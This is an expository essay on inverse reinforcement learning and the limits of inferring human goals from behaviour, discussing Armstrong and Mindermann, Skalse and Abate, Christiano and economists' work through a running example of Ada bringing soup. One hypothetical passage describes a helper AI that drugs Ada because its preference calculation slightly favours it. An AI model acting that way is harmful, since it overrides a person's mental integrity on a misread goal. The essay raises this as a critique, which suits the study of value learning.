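The last column is the whimsical reward function. In Ada's world, whimsy is therefore benevolence with the reward moved earlier, so that she gets the expected benefit of the soup when she delivers it. On an ill evening, delivering soup now beats staying at home by 0.67 under both models. For the benevolent Ada, all of the 0.67 comes from later days, while for the whimsical Ada it is the 1 she gets tonight minus 0.33 for the visits she may lose. We can infer the total from her choice, but not how it divides between tonight and later.

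The two Adas still disagree about the vaccine because of a further step hidden in the table. Suppose the reward can depend on how the neighbour is the next day. Shaping then gives 1.25 for a visit if he recovers and −1.25 if he stays ill. Soup works nine times in ten, so a visit averages 1. Replacing 1.25 and −1.25 with a flat 1 is an example of what Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call *S′-redistribution*, which changes the rewards for different next situations but keeps their average the same.

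As Skalse and Abate recount, Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping alone preserves the best policies however the world works, as long as the discount factor stays the same. So the version with 1.25 and −1.25 still favours the vaccine. Starting from a well evening, the vaccine is worth 3.35 to an Ada with those rewards, the same as to the benevolent Ada. A flat reward of 1 for each visit loses the connection between the visit and the recovery, and the vaccine is then worth −1.65 to her.

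### How much a noisy chooser gives away

A person who always takes the best option reveals little about how they rank the others. Suppose Ada could also telephone on ill evenings. If she always brings soup, nobody can tell whether she would rather phone than stay at home, and a helper would need to know that if there were no soup. Skalse and Abate prove that in every environment larger than a single situation with two acts, two reward functions can have the same best policies but rank the remaining policies differently.

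A noisily rational Ada would sometimes phone and sometimes stay at home, but she would more often do the one she preferred. For people like her, Skalse and Abate prove that shaping and S′-redistribution are the only changes to her goals that her choices don't reveal. Neither affects how she would rank any two policies in the environment where the interpreter observed her. A wrong guess about her noise level doesn't change that ranking either. A less reliable chooser is easier to read because her lapses show how much she cares about each alternative. This works only if the lapses follow the assumed formula, and people's errors often don't.

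Economists can model such a person as making no mistakes. They assume that she always takes her best option, but that which option is best depends partly on passing circumstances the observer can't see, such as a headache. Machine-learning researchers get the same formula by assuming that she values some randomness in her own choices. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two accounts predict exactly the same choices when their scales match. So an interpreter can't tell from the record of her choices whether Ada stays at home because she has a headache or because she likes variety.

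Under this formula, a count shows how much information about the reward function is missing from the policy. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) consider a world with n situations and k acts in each. The reward function contains n × k numbers, but the policy supplies only n × (k − 1), because the probabilities of the acts in each situation must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, which are the values of Φ for each situation. Cao and colleagues prove that whatever value an interpreter chooses for the future prospects of each situation, exactly one reward function agrees with both those values and the policy.

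Rawat and Rust give an extreme case from econometrics. If the reward for each act is the logarithm of the probability that a person takes it, the reward fits any noisily rational person perfectly, because it amounts to saying that she wants to behave the way she does. So for any person, benevolent or not, there is a possible person who makes the same choices but only wants to behave that way.

### The economists' anchor

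Economists can't stop there, because they want to predict how people will respond to untried policies. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long had some of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Its past offers little evidence of what a large tax cut would do, so the researchers estimated what car buyers want and then calculated how they would respond to one.

A common way to make the reward function unique is to assume that the reward for one act is known in every situation. Kang's example of such an *anchor* comes from a study of when to replace a bus engine, where the model includes the cost of a new engine, so the researcher doesn't have to infer it from behaviour. From the anchor act's reward and frequency, a researcher can calculate how good each situation is, then how good every other act is, and finally all the rewards.

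Kang calls the anchor a normalisation, not a restriction, because it excludes no pattern of preferences. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor can fit behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions in new conditions. Ada's case shows how both can be right. A researcher might well assume that an evening when Ada does nothing special is worth 0 to her, whether the neighbour is well or ill. If she is benevolent, this anchor is wrong, because she prefers evenings when the neighbour is well. The method then returns the last column of the table above, in which Ada is whimsical. That result matches every visit but wrongly predicts that she will refuse the vaccine.

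Some anchors have better support. Rawat and Rust mention a study of readers of serial fiction, who can stop after any episode. Someone who leaves a serial gets nothing more from it, so setting the reward for leaving to 0 is reasonable. That judgement depends on knowing what leaving a serial involves, which the reading data couldn't have shown.

Other predictions are correct whatever the anchor. If the council paid Ada a small sum for each visit, the payment wouldn't change how the illness develops. The benevolent function and its shaped double would still differ only by shaping, so they would predict the same response. Rawat and Rust cite general results of this kind, which show that some predictions hold even when the reward function isn't unique. The vaccine is different because it does change how the illness develops.

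### Watching the same person in a different world

An interpreter who can change the environment can learn much more about a person's goals. No experiment can distinguish reward functions that differ only by a constant or a scale factor, which Amin and Singh call *representational unidentifiability*. They use *experimental unidentifiability* for reward functions that really differ but fit the same behavior in the observed environment.

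In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square x. In the first maze, this could mean that only x is rewarding, or that another square, y, is mildly rewarding too and the agent passes through it whenever that doesn't lengthen the journey. When the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's new route shows that y is rewarding. A further maze shows that the agent settles for y if x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which gives a measure of how much less y is worth than x.

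Amin and Singh then imagine an experimenter who can build any environment. The experimenter first offers choices between pairs of situations and keeps the preferred ones until only the best is left, then finds the worst in a similar way. For every other situation, the agent chooses between staying there for certain and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. By adjusting the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent, the experimenter learns where the situation falls on a scale from 0 to 1. Many of these tests can run in the same environment, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations. About 21 environments would be enough to place 100 situations to within 0.01.

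Nobody has that much control over a person's life, as Amin and Singh acknowledge. They therefore also simulated an experimenter who could only move walls in a maze of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, their best result from a standard method still misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. They also attach rewards to situations, not acts. To represent the whimsical Ada, a researcher would have to think of treating "Ada has just brought soup and said her sentence" as a separate situation. A researcher who had listed only "well" and "ill" as situations would never have considered her.

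Cao and colleagues need only two environments, or one environment and two discount factors, to recover a person's rewards up to a constant. Their theorem covers rewards for acts as well as situations. The two settings must differ enough that only a constant could be a shaping term in both. The interpreter must also know the noise level, both discount factors and how both environments work. The person must be noisily rational and have the same reward function in both settings.

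A change in Ada's patience helps tell the two models apart. With a well day scored at 2.03, a noisily rational Ada brings soup on about 66% of ill evenings under either model. If her discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the benevolent Ada visits less often, on about 60% of ill evenings, because her reward comes later. The whimsical Ada visits more often, on about 69%, because she gets her reward at the door and worries less about losing future visits. An interpreter would need to observe roughly a hundred ill evenings to distinguish a gap of that size from chance. Cao and colleagues warn that the calculation magnifies measurement errors when the two settings are too similar.

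The requirement that the reward function stay the same is more troublesome. If the interpreter compares a patient person with an impatient one, the theorem applies only when both want the same thing, which is close to what the interpreter was trying to find out. Wrongly assuming that they do will sometimes show up, because no single reward function fits both policies. In Ada's small world the mistake would never show up, because she has so few choices that some reward function fits any pair of visiting rates.

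A deadline can also separate tonight's reward from later ones. Cao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, how a person's behaviour changes as a known end approaches reveals her rewards up to a constant. One condition is that the interpreter already knows what the final outcome is worth to her. Suppose Ada moves away tomorrow. If nothing after the move matters to her, a benevolent Ada has no reason to bring soup tonight, while a whimsical Ada does. But a kind person would normally still want her old neighbour to be well after the move, and would bring soup as usual. To use this test, the interpreter has to assume what Ada cares about after she leaves.

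Skalse and Abate show that, without such extra evidence, an interpreter who learns a reward function in one environment can go badly wrong by using it in another, even if the consequences of only one act differ slightly. Some reward functions that fit the first environment will be as far from the true one in the second as the paper's measure of distance allows. The same happens if the discount factor changes, except in worlds where acts make no difference to what follows.

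A small change could do this if Ada's benevolent reward function also gave 1,000 for each visit after which the neighbour recovers and −9,000 for each visit that leaves him ill. While soup works 90% of the time, these additions cancel on average. If a better recipe raised this to 91%, they would average 100 a visit and outweigh everything else. Nobody would seriously propose this reward function, and a sensible limit on the size of rewards would exclude it, so the worst case is less alarming than it sounds. But the whimsical function still gets the vaccine wrong, even though it contains no number larger than 1.

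### When the interpreter doesn't know the person's beliefs

All of these theorems assume that the interpreter knows what the person expects to happen. Economists usually meet this requirement by assuming *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs about what will follow their acts match the real probabilities. If that assumption is false, the error ends up in the inferred reward function. A driver who avoids a clear road because he wrongly thinks it is jammed will seem to dislike the road. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns more generally that inferred rewards can reflect beliefs that the model leaves out.

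Researchers can also infer beliefs from known goals. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that inferred what servers believe about their chances when they serve to one side or the other. To do this, the researchers assumed that winning the game is worth 1 to the server and losing it is worth 0. They also had to restrict the form that the beliefs could take. Knowing either a person's beliefs or their goals helps an interpreter infer the other, so the difficulty arises when the interpreter knows neither.

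Suppose a shop offers Ada vouchers for soup tomorrow. One kind is valid only if her neighbour is ill, and the other only if he is well. She has no preference between them. She may think he is equally likely to be ill or well, and value a voucher the same in either case. Or she may think the probability that he is ill is 0.2, and value a voucher four times as much if he is ill as if he is well.

| | Probability ill, well | Value of a voucher if ill, well | Probability × value |
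|---|---|---|---|
| First account | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Second account | 0.2, 0.8 | 4, 1 | 0.8, 0.8 |

More offers don't help tell the two accounts apart. On the first account, a bundle of x "ill" vouchers and y "well" vouchers is worth 0.5x + 0.5y to her. On the second it is worth 0.8x + 0.8y, which is 1.6 times as much for every bundle, so the two accounts rank the bundles identically. With any number of possible states, we can replace each probability p with any other positive probability q and multiply the value in that state by p/q without changing the ranking of bets.

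In economics, a person has *state-dependent utility* if how much she values something depends on which state of the world comes about. Savage's theory, with its unique probabilities, seems to rule this out. *Context-dependent Utilities* explains that, under one of his postulates, a person's preference between two fixed outcomes must be the same whichever event occurs.

But this postulate restricts only the order of her preferences. Ada prefers two vouchers to one whether her neighbour is ill or well, so she satisfies it on both accounts. The probability is unique only if the theorist also assumes that a given outcome has the same value in every state, and her bets can't test that assumption. It would be a strange assumption about soup, and it isn't obviously true of money either, since money is worth more to most people after their house has burned down.

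Jeffrey's theory, in which Karla's preferences left open where snow was more likely, has a milder form of the problem. In this theory, people rank possible pieces of news. Suppose a man waiting for a medical result thinks good and bad news equally likely, with values of 1 and −1. An interpreter could equally well give the good news a probability of 0.75 and a value of 0.67, and the bad news a probability of 0.25 and a value of −2. The man then looks more hopeful but also more afraid. Probability times value is still 0.5 for the good news and −0.5 for the bad, and all his preferences stay the same.

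In general, the interpreter sets the value of no news at 0 and picks a number c, which is 0.5 in this example. The interpreter then multiplies each probability P by 1 + cU, where U is the value of the news, and divides U by the same amount. This preserves the ranking as long as 1 + cU is positive for everything the person considers. The mathematician Ethan Bolker's theorem, which underlies Jeffrey's theory, usually doesn't determine c. The interpreter still has much less freedom than with the vouchers, because they can choose only c, not a new probability for every state.

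Researchers have also begun to study this kind of ambiguity in artificial agents. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which models of the world could explain an agent's behaviour, and which predictions about new conditions hold for all of them. Other researchers have built programs that estimate beliefs and goals together.

### Why did Alice call?

In the voucher example, the interpreter at least knows that Ada wants soup. Stuart Armstrong, who with Mindermann proved the theorem about irrational agents, gives a poker example in which even the direction of the goal is uncertain.

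Alice is playing Texas hold 'em, and everyone except her and Bob has folded. She has four tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two cards that would give him a straight flush. He has raised, and Alice has too little money left to raise again, so she can only call or fold. She might reason that Bob is very unlikely to hold those exact two cards, so she almost certainly has the better hand. Or she might notice how confidently he has been playing and conclude that he probably has them.

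Her goal is uncertain too. She may want to win money, or she may want to take Bob home and think he will be more receptive if he has just beaten her. In the second case, she wants to lose as much as possible on this hand.

| | Alice thinks she has the better hand | Alice thinks Bob has the better hand |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the money | Call | Fold |
| She wants Bob to win | Fold | Call |

If Alice calls in a poker hand against Bob, either she wants the money and expects to win, or she wants Bob to win and expects to lose. Her call rules out the other two combinations of goal and belief, but it doesn't rule out either goal or either belief on its own.

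Armstrong argues that Alice's behaviour in other hands or after the game may not reveal her goal either. If she played hard for money earlier in the evening, she may still have wanted to please Bob, thinking he would enjoy a final victory more against a strong opponent. If she leaves with Bob afterwards, she may still have wanted the money and see him as a consolation prize.

Asking Alice may not settle it either, because people have strong reasons to mislead others about both sexual interest and poker strategy. If she admits that she let Bob win, she may spoil her chances with him, and if she explains how she judged his hand, she helps everyone who plays against her later. She might also tell the truth, either to be honest or because she expects nobody to believe her. So the right rule for interpreting her answer depends on what she wants. Asking only about her beliefs ("Did you think you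 were ahead?") sounds more innocent, but an honest reply would reveal her goal to anyone who had seen the table above.

One objection is that the puzzle depends on giving Alice only two options. If she could also raise, for instance, her choice might distinguish the four combinations of belief and goal. Armstrong accepts this, but replies that the original list of beliefs and goals was just as short. Once Alice can raise, the interpreter has to consider how she expects Bob to respond. She might also dislike risk, or want some mixture of money and Bob. He concludes that it isn't clear whether a more realistic version would be easier.

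That is a fair reply to someone who expects more observation alone to solve the problem, but it doesn't show that observation must always fall behind. Amin and Singh's results suggest a better experiment, in a situation chosen to remove one of the unknowns. For example, Alice could see Bob's cards before she decides, without his knowing. When she is ahead, she will now call if she wants the money and fold if she wants Bob to win. This works only if she doesn't know anyone is testing her, because a player who wants to keep her interest in Bob private might call anyway.

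## Proofs about fallible people: why any goal can fit any behaviour

The people in the last section's theorems chose perfectly or made random errors that followed a known formula. Real people also make systematic errors. They put off what they mean to do, they mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, and an irrelevant number can change what they will pay for chocolate. An interpreter who doesn't know how someone errs has to infer both that person's planner and their reward function from the same behaviour.

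Armstrong and Mindermann asked how far this is possible with unlimited evidence. Their interpreter, like the one in those theorems, already knows the person's full policy, so it would learn nothing from watching longer. The policy covers vaccines, deadlines, rearranged mazes and any other situation an experimenter might set up as a test. The interpreter only has to divide the policy into a goal and a way of pursuing it.

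### Every goal fits, given the right planner

Call the planner p, the reward function R and the policy π. The pair (p, R) explains the person if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p return π whatever reward function it receives.

The difficulty seems to extend beyond that planner, which describes the strange case of someone whose goals have no influence on her conduct. Suppose Ada is benevolent, whimsical or malicious, where a malicious Ada wants her neighbour to be ill. On evenings when the neighbour is ill, she either brings soup or stays at home. A planner assigns one of these two acts to each of the three goals, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 planners, and for each goal four of the eight lead to soup. If the interpreter thinks all eight are equally likely, soup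 has a probability of one half under every goal, so seeing Ada bring it doesn't change the odds between the goals.

Now suppose the interpreter is 90% sure that Ada pursues her goal competently, and spreads the other 10% evenly over the eight planners. A competent Ada brings soup if she is benevolent or whimsical and stays at home if she is malicious. Soup then has a probability of 0.95 under the first two goals and 0.05 under malice, so seeing it multiplies the odds against malice by 19. The soup is now strong evidence against malice, but only because the interpreter assumed Ada was probably competent, which it didn't learn from her.

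Observing Ada in new situations no longer settles what she wants either. If she never errs, offering her the vaccine for her neighbour shows whether she is benevolent or whimsical. But if she can err, a whimsical Ada who thinks only about tonight might accept it without realising that it will end her visits, and a benevolent Ada might refuse it because she wrongly thinks it is dangerous. For this reason, Armstrong and Mindermann consider this ambiguity worse than the kinds Amin and Singh described, which are harmless or disappear when an experimenter can vary the environment freely.

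### Three degenerate explanations of Ada

Armstrong and Mindermann call three of the pairs that fit a policy *degenerate*. Anyone who knows what a person does can construct all three without thinking about what the person is like.

| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about Ada |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows π whatever the goal | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and brings soup anyway |
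| Greedy: takes the act with the highest reward now | 1 for the act that π prescribes, 0 for any other | She wants to do whatever she does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the act with the lowest reward now | −1 for the act that π prescribes, 0 for any other | She hates bringing soup more than staying at home, so she brings it |

All three fit her behaviour perfectly, but none is useful to a helper. If Ada wants nothing, every outcome is equally good. If she wants to do whatever she does, she already gets the highest possible score, 1, every day, so the vaccine makes no difference to her. (The whimsical Ada is different because she gets her reward only on the evenings when she visits.) If Ada hates what she does, a helper should stop her from bringing soup.

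A fourth construction takes any explanation (p, R) and reverses both the planner and the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann write −p for the planner that treats each reward function as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). The pair (−p, −R) then gives the same policy as (p, R), because the two reversals cancel. If Ada is in fact competent and benevolent, the reversed explanation describes her as wanting her neighbour to be ill and always picking the worst possible plan for making him ill, and a helper who believed it would try to keep him ill for her.

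### Half of the worst possible regret

How badly could a helper do by acting on the wrong explanation? The *regret* of a helper's policy, for a given goal, is the best score that any policy could achieve for that goal minus the score that the helper's policy achieves. Armstrong and Mindermann take over a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 about learners that see a corrupted version of their own rewards. Whatever policy h the helper follows,

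max over R of Reg(h, R) ≥ ½ × max over h′ and R of Reg(h′, R)

The right-hand side is half the largest regret that any policy could have for any goal, so every policy has at least that much regret for some goal.

Anything that raises the score for a goal lowers the score for its exact opposite by the same amount. For the goal with the largest possible regret and its opposite, the helper's two regrets therefore always add up to at least that largest regret, so one of them must be at least half of it. For example, a helper might decide the fraction w of evenings on which Ada's neighbour is well. The regret is 1 − w if Ada is benevolent and w if she is malicious, so the helper can guarantee a regret of no more than a half only by keeping the neighbour well on exactly half of the evenings.

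Nobody would want that helper. The bound applies to the worst case, however unlikely that case is. An interpreter who thinks malice very unlikely can keep the neighbour well and expect little regret, though that judgement is another assumption about Ada. One reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper thought the bound added little to the earlier theorem and that the real contribution was the argument about simplicity.

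### Why simple explanations don't settle it

Theorems of this kind usually have an obvious remedy. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points on a graph, and scientists choose a simple one. An interpreter could likewise prefer the simplest pair that fits.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. A million nines in a row have low complexity, because a short program can print them. A million dice rolls almost certainly have high complexity, because the shortest program usually has to list them. Preferring simpler explanations then means giving them higher starting probabilities, typically by halving an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program.

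On this measure, the degenerate pairs are at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. Suppose the simplest pair that explains Ada takes a program of 1,000,000 bits. Running its planner on its reward function produces her policy, and the instruction to do so might take another 50 bits. Turning the policy into a degenerate pair takes one more short instruction, such as "ignore the goal and do this" or "score this 1 and everything else 0, then take the highest score". If that also takes 50 bits, the degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,100 bits.

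The reversed pair is at least as hard to exclude, because it differs from the original by only two minus signs. A program might hold a table of scores and pick the plan with the lowest total. If the table gives 1 for each evening the neighbour is ill, the program brings soup. An engineer would call the scores costs and conclude that the program aims for a healthy neighbour, while someone who took them for rewards would conclude that it aims for a sick neighbour and plans terribly. Both describe the same program, so we can't tell from its length who is right.

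How much of this is proved depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if operations like running a planner, reversing a sign or picking the largest number each add at most a small number of bits, c. They prove that in such a language each degenerate pair is within c bits of the simplest pair that fits, and that (−p, −R) is within c bits of (p, R). But someone could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the correct explanation of Ada and every other explanation takes pages. Switching between two languages changes complexity by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and researchers have no agreed test for which languages are reasonable.

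The size of c matters. If each extra bit halves the probability, a gap of 100 bits makes an explanation about 10³⁰ times less likely, so a pair could be "nearly as simple" as another and still not be worth considering. A reviewer of an early draft complained about a constant of this kind and asked for an upper limit on it. The constant is less of a concern for the reversed pair, since two minus signs should add very few bits.

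### The part that is only a conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that simplicity favours the degenerate pairs also requires the sensible explanation of a person to be clearly more complex than those pairs. A sensible explanation, in their sense, agrees with human judgements about what people want and when they are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this explanation is clearly more complex, and give three supporting arguments.

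The first argument is that human irrationality is full of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible explanation has to imply how large this effect is, whom it affects, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The second argument is that people disagree about what counts as irrational, and observing someone's behaviour can't settle the disagreement. A psychologist found that Americans and Indians explained the same conduct in systematically different ways. In another experiment, people disagreed about which answer to a puzzle about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. So an explanation that separates Ada's goals from her errors also reflects the culture and history of whoever gives it. The third argument is that people have looked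 for a simple method of separating goals from errors for several thousand years and haven't found one.

These are reasons to think the sensible explanation is complicated, but the conjecture requires it to be more complicated than the shortest program for the policy. If Ada's conduct comes from a goal and a set of biases, the shortest program for her policy might work by running her real planner on her real goal. Each degenerate pair would then have to contain that program plus a little more, so the sensible explanation would be slightly simpler. The argument that behaviour can't determine what counts as an error gives some reason to expect a sensible explanation to need extra information. But it doesn't prove the conjecture, because every explanation, including the simplest, contains some choices that the policy doesn't determine. The problem of the reversed pair doesn't depend on the conjecture,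 because even if the sensible explanation were the simplest of all, its opposite would be almost as simple.

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered measures that count a program's running time as well as its length, and found that the Ada who wants nothing remains among the simplest, since ignoring a goal takes no time. The other two degenerate pairs also remain among the simplest if the planner can read the program that computes the rewards. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial half. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but still allows mixtures, such as an Ada who wants nothing on weekdays and, at weekends, wants to do whatever she does.

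Machine-learning researchers rarely use Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general. They use *regularisation*, which penalises complicated models during training. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, introducing a shorter version of the proof by Armstrong, notes that the proof doesn't clearly extend to every such penalty, though he thinks it suggests that these penalties would fail too.

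### Harmless for prediction, serious for help

Physics has the same kind of ambiguity, but it does no harm there. Armstrong makes this comparison in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, using a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Any observation that counted against the angels would also count against general relativity. Simplicity favours general relativity, but an engineer who believed in the angels would build the same satellites.

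Someone who only wants to predict Ada also doesn't need to choose between the pairs that fit her policy, because they all give the same predictions in every situation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends treating a thing as if it had beliefs and desires when doing so helps to predict it. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong contrasts this with attributing preferences to people in order to satisfy them, which requires more than good predictions. An AI that predicted human behaviour perfectly, he writes, could "still conclude that humans are fully rational", and "it would not be wrong".

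A helper can't be so relaxed, as the vaccine example showed. A commenter on Armstrong's post about the angels gives another example, of a man who drinks a lot of coffee. If the coffee is a mistake, a helper should help him drink less. But a different theory of mistakes would imply that everyone wants heroin and wrongly avoids it, if people who try it go on to seek it out. Both theories can fit everything people do, so bad predictions aren't why almost everybody rejects the one about heroin.

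The ambiguity also affects whether a helper should change the person. Armstrong imagines an agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses a different button. The switch may have forced the agent to act against its wishes, freed it to do what it wanted all along, or changed what it wants. The agent's full program is known, and it fits all three descriptions.

Armstrong and Mindermann show how a helper could exploit this. Suppose a helper is 99% sure that Ada's goal is her neighbour's health, but thinks there is a 1% chance that whatever she wants after taking a drug would also count as her real goal. The drug would make her perfectly content every day while she carried on bringing soup. Her score averages 0.82 without the drug, and her expected score with it is 0.99 × 0.82 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.822. The helper therefore gives her the drug, because the gain is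 tiny but nothing in the calculation counts against drugging her. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their framework does not yet account for ideas like mental integrity or self-determination.

### Why a model of mistakes is unavoidable

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar position less formally. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, he imagines an interpreter with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible series of observations. The interpreter only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants, but Christiano thought researchers had made very little progress on this task.

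Christiano's argument starts from the purpose of inferring goals. A program can match an expert by imitating her, and a more accurate model of her is always better for this. To outperform her, it has to distinguish the behaviour to keep from the behaviour to correct. A model of her mistakes provides this distinction, which is why he calls it "the main affair". But accuracy can't be the test of such a model, because a perfectly accurate model of the expert would reproduce her mistakes without marking them as mistakes.

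He accepts that simple models of error work well enough for narrow tasks like driving, but doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also doubts that the brain has any principled aim that could be inferred. If it has one, he thinks it is most likely reproductive success, which isn't what people want when they ask for help.

An interpreter who assumes that people make no mistakes doesn't have to choose a model of mistakes, but does have to explain every lapse by a more peculiar desire. On that assumption, somebody who fails to achieve a goal must have wanted to fail. Another option is to learn the planner first, in tasks where the goal is plain. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), which cites Armstrong and Mindermann's result as a current limit on the field, mentions a study that estimated drivers' expertise by assuming that they didn't want to hit obstacles. This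 can work well, provided the assumption is right and people err in the same way when the goal is less obvious.

### Economists on mistakes

Economists traditionally judge whether a policy makes people better off by what people would choose, assuming they choose rationally. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, argue that even rational choices don't reveal well-being without further assumptions, because people may care about which options they have as well as which one they take. Someone who always shares when she can may enjoy sharing, or she may share only to avoid guilt and be happier without the opportunity. Similarly, if Ada visits her neighbour out of guilt, she might be relieved to hear that the neighbour is moving away, but her choices between soup and staying at home wouldn't show that she would be relieved.

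So economists rely on assumptions to infer goals from behaviour whether or not they allow for mistakes. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), Kőszegi and Rabin propose assumptions under which behaviour reveals goals and errors together. They first look for a choice in which the person's goal is obvious, and use it to infer what she believes. If her beliefs are wrong, they look for a general theory of the error and use it to interpret choices where her goal is less obvious.

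Their main example is a woman who bets on a fair coin. After three heads in a row, she prefers a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails to one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. Her choice pays $102.50 on average, and the other bet pays $105. After three tails she makes the opposite mistake, and without any earlier flips she takes the better bet. If she values money the same however the coin lands, she must believe after a streak that the other side is due, which is the gambler's fallacy.

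Once we know this, her odder choices make sense. After three heads, she prefers a bet that gives her four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to one that gives her five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. She is giving up a piece of fruit to get oranges on tails, which she thinks more likely, so she presumably likes oranges better. An interpreter who assumed she understood coins couldn't have drawn this conclusion.

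She might instead be a whimsical gambler, who understands coins but likes betting on a change for its own sake. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that such a rational model can always reproduce both the behaviour and the conclusions about well-being that a theory of mistakes yields. They reject it because it is psychologically implausible and useless elsewhere, whereas the gambler's fallacy helps explain many other choices. These are good reasons, stronger than a bare preference for short programs. They draw on knowledge of what people tend to want and how they tend to go wrong, which the woman's bets didn't supply.

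Sometimes more than one theory of the mistake is plausible. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who plans to give birth without anaesthetic, and would commit herself to that now, but asks for anaesthetic when the time comes. Her later choice serves her better if she couldn't imagine the pain in advance, but her earlier choice does if she knew what it would be like and lost her resolve. Her behaviour shows only that she mispredicted herself. Kőszegi and Rabin answer that economists can look for other behaviour that would tell the two theories apart, as they do with any rival theories. That will often work in practice, though Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that it can work only if economists restrict which theories they consider.

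Another approach is to let people identify their own mistakes. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen reports a laboratory experiment in which people said which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow and then chose between lotteries. Those whose choices broke a rule they had endorsed could reconsider, and many changed their choices to fit the rule. This is useful evidence about which choices people are willing to disown, but an interpreter who counts those choices as errors has to trust the revised choice over the original.

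Some evidence also suggests that the problem is smaller than it looks. Bouacida and Martin (2019) tested two cautious methods that infer welfare from people's inconsistent choices without a model of their mistakes. In standard laboratory and field data, the methods left little ambiguity about what most people should get. So for many everyday choices, economists may not need to agree on a theory of mistakes. But they still have to assume that what people mostly choose is mostly good for them, which is false under the heroin theory.

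### Kasparov, common sense and evolution

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped found inverse reinforcement learning, doubted that Armstrong and Mindermann's result mattered in practice. He pointed to a game that the world chess champion Garry Kasparov won against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. He argued that it would be ridiculous to suppose Kasparov was trying to lose and won by mistake.

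Armstrong agrees that it would be ridiculous. In *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*, he replies that he has tried to lose at chess to his young daughter, and sometimes failed because she missed the chance he had left her. If Kasparov played his daughter for Monopoly money, nobody would assume that he was trying to win. We can tell from the context whether someone is playing to win, but only if we know what the context implies. US dollars and Monopoly dollars are both coloured pieces of paper, and observing behaviour alone wouldn't automatically show a machine which ones people care about.

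The reply explains where our confidence about Kasparov comes from but doesn't show that it is misplaced. Rules about context can fail, though. In 1919, several Chicago White Sox players deliberately lost baseball's World Series, in public and for high stakes, because gamblers had paid them to.

A more general objection is that people work out what others want all the time. They often agree, and the person concerned often confirms that they are right. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that their theorem applies to human interpreters too, so people who agree must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they didn't derive from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, because they settle which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

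Evolution is a plausible source of these assumptions. Humans have similar brains, and ancestors who could tell what their neighbours wanted had an advantage. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong writes of "empathy machinery", which makes judging other people's motives feel simple, although it would be hard to write as a program. This explains the agreement without contradicting the theorem. The agreement is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because when Ada confirms what her neighbour thinks of her, both may be relying on the same inherited assumptions.

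The objection seems right for ordinary dealings between people. Assumptions that evolved for judging humans are a sensible basis for judging humans, even though no amount of behaviour could have proved them. They are less reliable in situations very unlike those they evolved for, and a machine doesn't have them unless somebody supplies them. A programmer who collects examples of what users "really" want supplies them, perhaps without realising it. Text written by people also contains such assumptions, which is why Armstrong now looks to language models as a source.

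Evolution might also help an interpreter directly. If natural selection shaped people, their goals may roughly track reproductive success, and their apparent biases may be efficient uses of a limited brain. Armstrong and Mindermann allow that this could in theory narrow down the planner. They object that this would be extremely difficult, and that it assumes human goals are much the same as evolution's, which they think is plainly false. People who use contraception, for example, limit their reproduction without being mistaken about what they want.

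A last possibility is that a few obvious assumptions are enough. In the discussion of Armstrong's shorter proof, one commenter described picking up a knife and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. He thought this ruled out any reward function on which he preferred the stabbing, and that many such examples would rule out most of the dangerous ones. Armstrong replied that particular reward functions are easy to exclude but very many remain, and that someone who adds examples until only the right reward function is left has written that function by hand.

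Ada's case supports both sides. Suppose we assume only that people get what they want more often than they would by acting at random. This mild assumption excludes the most alarming explanations, which are the Ada who wants nothing, the Ada who always does what she hates and the malicious Ada who plans terribly. But the Ada who wants to do whatever she does fits the assumption perfectly, and the whimsical Ada fits it too. To exclude them, we need an assumption about what people are likely to want.

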